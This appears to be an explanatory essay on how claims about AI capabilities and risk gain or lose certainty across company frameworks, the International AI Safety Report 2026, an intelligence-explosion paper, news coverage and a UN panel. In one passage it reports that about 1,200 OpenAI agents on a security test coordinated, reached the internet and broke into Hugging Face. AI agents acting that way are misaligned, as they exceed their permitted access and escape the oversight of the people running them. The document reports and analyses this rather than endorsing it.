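AI companies have to choose safeguards before such questions are settled. Several have published frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the protections required for each. A company can do without those protections if tests clearly show that a model lacks the ability, and may apply them if the tests show that the model has it or are inconclusive.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections against misuse for weapons. It said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but could no longer clearly rule it out.

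Applying strict safeguards to a model that probably isn't dangerous makes sense when the possible harm is severe. But the safety level then describes how the company treats the model, and readers may mistake it for a finding about what the model can do. Suppose a company applies strict safeguards whenever it thinks there is at least a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the chance averages 30% across the ten models that qualify. About three of the ten should have the ability. A journalist who writes that all ten have it will be wrong about roughly seven of them, even though the company followed its rule.

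The phrase "cannot rule out" can also reflect a poor test more than a strong model. METR's time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, so METR would have struggled to rule out much about the model if it had relied on them alone. Better tests could remove the reason for a precaution even if the model stayed the same.

Outsiders can also turn uncertainty about an ability into a claim that it exists. After METR's study of Anthropic, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that it "looks like" the company had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. This was a hedged interpretation of two documents. If the threshold were a doubling of the rate of progress, METR's interval of 1.3 to 3 times would not establish whether Anthropic had crossed it.

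On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the top level for cyber abilities in its framework. On 1 September, OpenAI placed Astra at that level.

New tests could explain the change, in which case the firmer wording was justified and there was no drift. OpenAI may instead have decided that an unresolved doubt was enough to assign the level, as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4, so that the label changed while the evidence stayed the same. OpenAI could also have changed its definition of Critical. The two announcements would look alike in all three cases, so they are not enough to show that OpenAI proved in September what it had only suspected in August.

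Without a dated test result, it is unclear which of these explanations accounts for the change. A journalist can accurately write that OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, but needs the test results to write that Astra can break into well-defended systems by itself.

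## Joint expert reports on AI

OpenAI was judging its own model when it classified Astra. Governments have also asked outside experts to assess AI together, as they do for the climate. The largest such effort began after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England and has produced two editions of its report. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, came out in February 2026.

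### Who writes the safety report

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, chairs the project and has final responsibility for the text. A team of just over 30 people writes it, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. The writers then send a full draft to an advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) explain on Bengio's website that 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of the panel.

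Governments can comment through their nominees but, unlike at the IPCC, they do not approve the text. The panel gives "technical feedback only", and the writers take up comments "where appropriate". The British government, however, commissioned the work and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to the International AI Safety Report's press release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also reviewed the draft.

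Governments don't have to agree to the text, so none can block a sentence, but each can easily disown one. The report carries a disclaimer that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any government, any contributor or even the chair. Bengio therefore cannot claim, as the IPCC's chairman did, that governments own the findings.

The disclaimer also takes the place of individual dissents. The writers acknowledge in the introduction that contributors "differ on some points", but don't name the points or the people. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who warns of extinction, and Thomas Dietterich, who criticized AI Impacts' survey. Readers of the summary can't tell how far apart the two were on any finding. The summary does report disagreement within a field, such as among economists about how many jobs AI will destroy.

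When experts don't need to agree on a common position, their report can include opposing views. In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automating AI research. The workshop report opens with the view that full automation is on the way, followed by the view that AI is "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

### "Likely" without a number

The safety report's executive summary has no confidence or likelihood ratings like the IPCC's. It uses ordinary words, and the same word can cover very different claims. For example, "likely" appears both in the claim that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks" and in the claim that safety measures "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents". Many economists would dispute the first claim, while the second is close to certain. On the IPCC's scale, "likely" means a probability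 of at least 66%, and the second claim could be rated "virtually certain".

"Plausible" is vaguer still. Bengio and colleagues write that it is plausible that by 2030 AI progress will slow down, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically. That covers every possibility and leaves readers to guess which is most probable. In his foreword, Bengio says the new edition includes forecasts and scenarios from the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD to help policymakers understand the range of outcomes.

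### Nine claims in two wordings

The executive summary shares many claims with the report's list of key developments, its introduction and the opening of its first chapter. The table compares nine of these claims.

| Claim | Executive summary | Elsewhere in the report | Certainty in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers use AI | They "are actively using" it | AI companies' analyses "indicate" that they do | Higher |
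| Test scores and real use | Tests do "not reliably predict real-world utility or risk" | Performance in tests "often seems to overstate" usefulness | Higher |
| Expert-level ability | Systems "excel in many complex domains" | Leading systems match experts "on standardised evaluations" | Higher |
| Progress to 2030 | Trends are "consistent with continued improvement" | Investment "is expected to drive" continued progress | Lower |
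| Harm from AI-generated content | Data on how common and severe it is "remains limited" | "Robust empirical evidence" | Lower |
| Help for novices with weapons | Developers "could not exclude the possibility" | They could not "confidently rule out the possibility" | Same |
| Tests that miss dangerous abilities | Abilities "could" go undetected | Abilities "could" go undetected | Same |
| False information | Systems "sometimes" make things up | They do so "at times" | Same |
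| Legal requirements | "A small number" of regimes "are beginning" to set them | "A few" jurisdictions "are beginning" to | Same |

Three claims are firmer in the summary, two are weaker and four are about the same. Scoring one pair differently could remove this small lean towards certainty. The sample is also small and hand-picked, lacks the blind scoring that a proper test needs, and leaves out the long chapters on individual risks, which contain most of the evidence. It shows no strong shift in either direction, but could easily miss a moderate one.

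The claim about cyberattacks changed the most. The list of key developments attributes the evidence to AI companies, which sell the tools in question and may want to show that they are watching for misuse. The summary states the same claim as fact. The companies may well be right, but a reader who distrusts them would want to know that the evidence came from them.

The claim about tests became broader as well as firmer. In the first chapter, the writers say only that high scores tend to overstate a system's usefulness. The summary extends this to risk but does not specify whether tests overstate or understate the risk. The third firmer claim is a weaker example because the preceding sentence in the summary limits it to "leading systems", which "may excel" at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones.

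The report also overstates its experts' role in writing it. According to the executive summary, the writers had "guidance from over 100 independent experts". The introduction calls these experts the "writing team", although most of them only advised or reviewed. Someone citing the introduction could claim that 100 experts wrote the whole report, much as the press officer in the dam example attributed the view of nine panel members to their entire profession.

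News coverage changed the wording further. According to the summary, technical safeguards "are improving but still show significant limitations". The International AI Safety Report's press release likewise states that many safeguards are improving but that risk management techniques are still "fallible". The headline of *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the German technology site heise online, states that existing practices "are insufficient". That is fair for high-stakes uses, where Bengio and colleagues write that current techniques can't make systems reliable enough, but as a description of all safety practices it leaves out the improvement.

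### What changed since the 2025 edition

In their one direct comparison with the time of the previous edition, Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can now "reliably complete some tasks" that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The hedge "some" applies to both dates, so the increase reflects better systems rather than more confident wording.

The comparison is sound only if "reliably" means the same thing at both dates. The gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons shows that an author could report a tenfold gain without new evidence by lowering the required success rate and not saying so.

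The 2026 edition also has a narrower scope. It covers only "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, while the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio says the experts chose the emerging risks partly because these risks are so uncertain. The IPCC's summaries are selected in the opposite direction, since the 2026 edition leaves out some better-documented harms and keeps those that need more hedges. Anyone who counted cautious words in the two editions might therefore mistake the change in scope for a loss of confidence among the experts.

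The 2026 summary gives one reassurance without a hedge, about the risk that AI systems escape human control for good. It states that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". The writers used evidence published before December 2025. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a security test coordinated with one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The statement may still be correct, because the writers define loss of control as having no clear way to regain it, but the incident is new evidence for adding a hedge in the next edition.

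### The paper on an intelligence explosion

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al.), a warning about AI that improves itself. They include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Eight of the 22 had helped to write, advise on or review the 2026 safety report. But this time no government had asked them to write, and the paper recommends policies, which the safety report avoids doing.

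They use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI speeding up its own development until years of progress take months or less. They write that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest that AI research projects lasting months "will be automated by mid-2028". They explain in a note that these extrapolations extend the trend in METR's time horizons, which had doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with every seven months before.

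The note doesn't mention that METR's main horizon is for a 50% success rate. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours for 50% success and 70 minutes for 80%. To show the difference this makes, the table extends both estimates to June 2028, counting 160 working hours as a month.

| Horizon doubles every | Task length at 50% success | Task length at 80% success |
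|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5 weeks | 2 days |
| 4 months | 10 months | 4 weeks |
| 3 months | 4 years | 5 months |

The forecast is "tentative", and "will be" is too strong, because the result depends on which pace continues. The forecast holds at the recent pace, even for the higher success rate, but at the older pace it fails for projects of several months, even if only half the attempts need to succeed. Projects that long are also far beyond what METR can reliably measure.

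Automating research would not by itself cause an explosion, because new ideas also become harder to find. Chan and colleagues compare the two effects with a number, r. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because better AI then adds research power faster than the problems get harder, and fades if r is below 1.

They take estimates from three areas of AI research, with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, each doubling of software quality would then take 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

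4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks. This assumes that AI has fully automated research, that r stays the same, and that nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power, slows progress.

Chan and colleagues call the uncertainty in r "substantial" in the main text but give the ranges in an endnote. The 90% intervals are about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three include values below 1, which would mean no explosion. At 0.73, each doubling could take about 21% longer than the last. Chan and colleagues also warn that the estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly, which may have made r look too high, though other omissions may have made it look too low.

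Overall, they judge that the gains from automation "have not yet reached the threshold" for an explosion but that newer systems are "likely approaching" it. According to another note, crossing the threshold is a necessary condition for an explosion. AI could therefore cross it without an explosion following.

Chan, Winter and colleagues worded their view of AI R&D automation differently in their paper's abstract, its body and a web summary. In the abstract, they write that AI is "on track to automate most AI R&D work" in the next few years and might automate all of it. In the body, they write that readers should "expect much more substantial automation" and that full automation "should be taken seriously". In the web summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), they write only that "some experts think" full automation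 could come within the next few years. The evidence is the same in all three, so the abstract's greater certainty about most of the work is drift that the authors themselves introduced.

### How journalists reported it

The paper reached readers in several languages within days:

| Text | Automation of research | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, main text | "Tentative extrapolations" suggest that months-long projects "will be automated by mid-2028" | "Possible" |
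| Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close* | "Tentative extrapolations" suggest they "could be" | AI "could set off" one |
| Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) | Projections show that they may be, by mid-2028 | Newest systems are probably nearing the turning point |
| Jeong (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* | The researchers think most could be, within two years | Could follow if the trend continues |
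| InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο* (2026) | Some experts think full automation could come within years | An uncertain prospect |
| Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* | No date | "Far from certain", but self-improving models "will create" one |

Stan, writing for the technology site The Next Web, kept "tentative" and changed "will be" to "could be", which made the claim more cautious than the original. Exame, a Brazilian magazine, dropped "tentative" but kept the tenfold speedup conditional on nothing holding the process back. The phrase about a turning point closely follows the paper's "likely approaching that threshold", though it sounds dramatic.

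"Within two years" is also a fair rounding, since mid-2028 was 21 months away. Jeong, a reporter for the South Korean site iNews24, made a bigger change by presenting the date as the researchers' own judgement, when they had only reported that some extrapolations pointed to it.

Olson's article for Axios contradicts itself. Near the top, it says that models able to automate their own improvement "will create" an explosion. Further down, it says that such an explosion is "far from certain", so a reader who stops early sees the forecast without the hedge.

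Headlines also stated the possibility more firmly. HotNews.ro titled its Romanian article, which was based on the Guardian's, *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* ("AI's 'godfathers' are worried that the technology will undergo a dangerous 'explosion'"). The article itself quotes the paper's line that preliminary evidence suggests an explosion is possible.

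How certain a news story sounded also depended on which of the researchers' texts the journalist used. The Greek site InfoCom closely follows the web summary and keeps its milder wording, "some experts". Exame repeats the abstract's claim that AI is on track to automate most of the work. As with university press releases on health, some of the certainty in the news was already in the material researchers gave journalists.

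### The United Nations panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a permanent body closer to the IPCC. Its 40 members serve until February 2029 and publish a report each year, according to Minkara, of the UN's Washington information centre. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the assembly approved the members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against.

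The panel released its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July. A full assessment is due in 2027. In its press release, the United Nations (2026) states the main warning without a hedge, saying that current safeguards "cannot keep pace" with what AI can do. The safety report's finding that safeguards are improving is compatible with this, since they can improve and still fall behind. But the two statements leave different impressions, and the press release gives no probability or confidence rating for the warning.

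The panel acknowledged uncertainty about timing. A summary reposted in beSpacific's *UN* describes its concern that policymakers may get clear evidence only when it is "too late to act on it", which is an argument for acting on incomplete evidence. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres used the assessment to urge governments not to wait. UN News (2026) reported him as saying "The science is here" and "we can no longer say we did not know". The panel's concern about timing supports his call to act, but his words suggest that the clear evidence has already arrived.

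### Who gains from which wording

Guterres called for governments to act, and so did the September paper. Supporters of such warnings can make them stronger still. In September, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI soon, and that "most people could die". Semafor's headline was *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The headline left out "meaningful risk" and referred to extinction, which is a larger claim than the death of most people.

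Other people gain from reassurance. Veja's *Máquinas poderosas*, a Brazilian account of the same month's debate, quotes a spokesman for China's foreign ministry complaining that threatening stories would disrupt international cooperation on AI. President Trump opposed cutting investment, saying that whoever wins in AI "wins everything". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that the industry does not need to be slowed down, because each laboratory already has reason to train its models safely. None of them was disputing a particular estimate, but each gave officials a reason to prefer a calmer summary.

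AI developers can also gain from sounding alarming. A company that warns the public that its models may soon design their own successors is also advertising to investors. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that leading developers believed AI had begun to speed up its own evolution. The reporters added a hedge that the developers had not: "If these moguls are right".

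It is hard to tell what interests lie behind the September paper. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that would benefit if investors believed in an intelligence explosion, but they also asked governments to supervise those companies and consider limits on how fast AI improves. All the authors signed in a personal capacity, and they warned that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except its favourite.

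The experts' motives matter less than the source of their figures. The evidence that AI is taking over research includes Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development done with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Anthropic produced that figure itself and has reasons both to impress and to warn. Chan and colleagues want governments to require such figures in a standard form and to consider placing independent auditors inside the companies, so that someone without a stake could check future figures.
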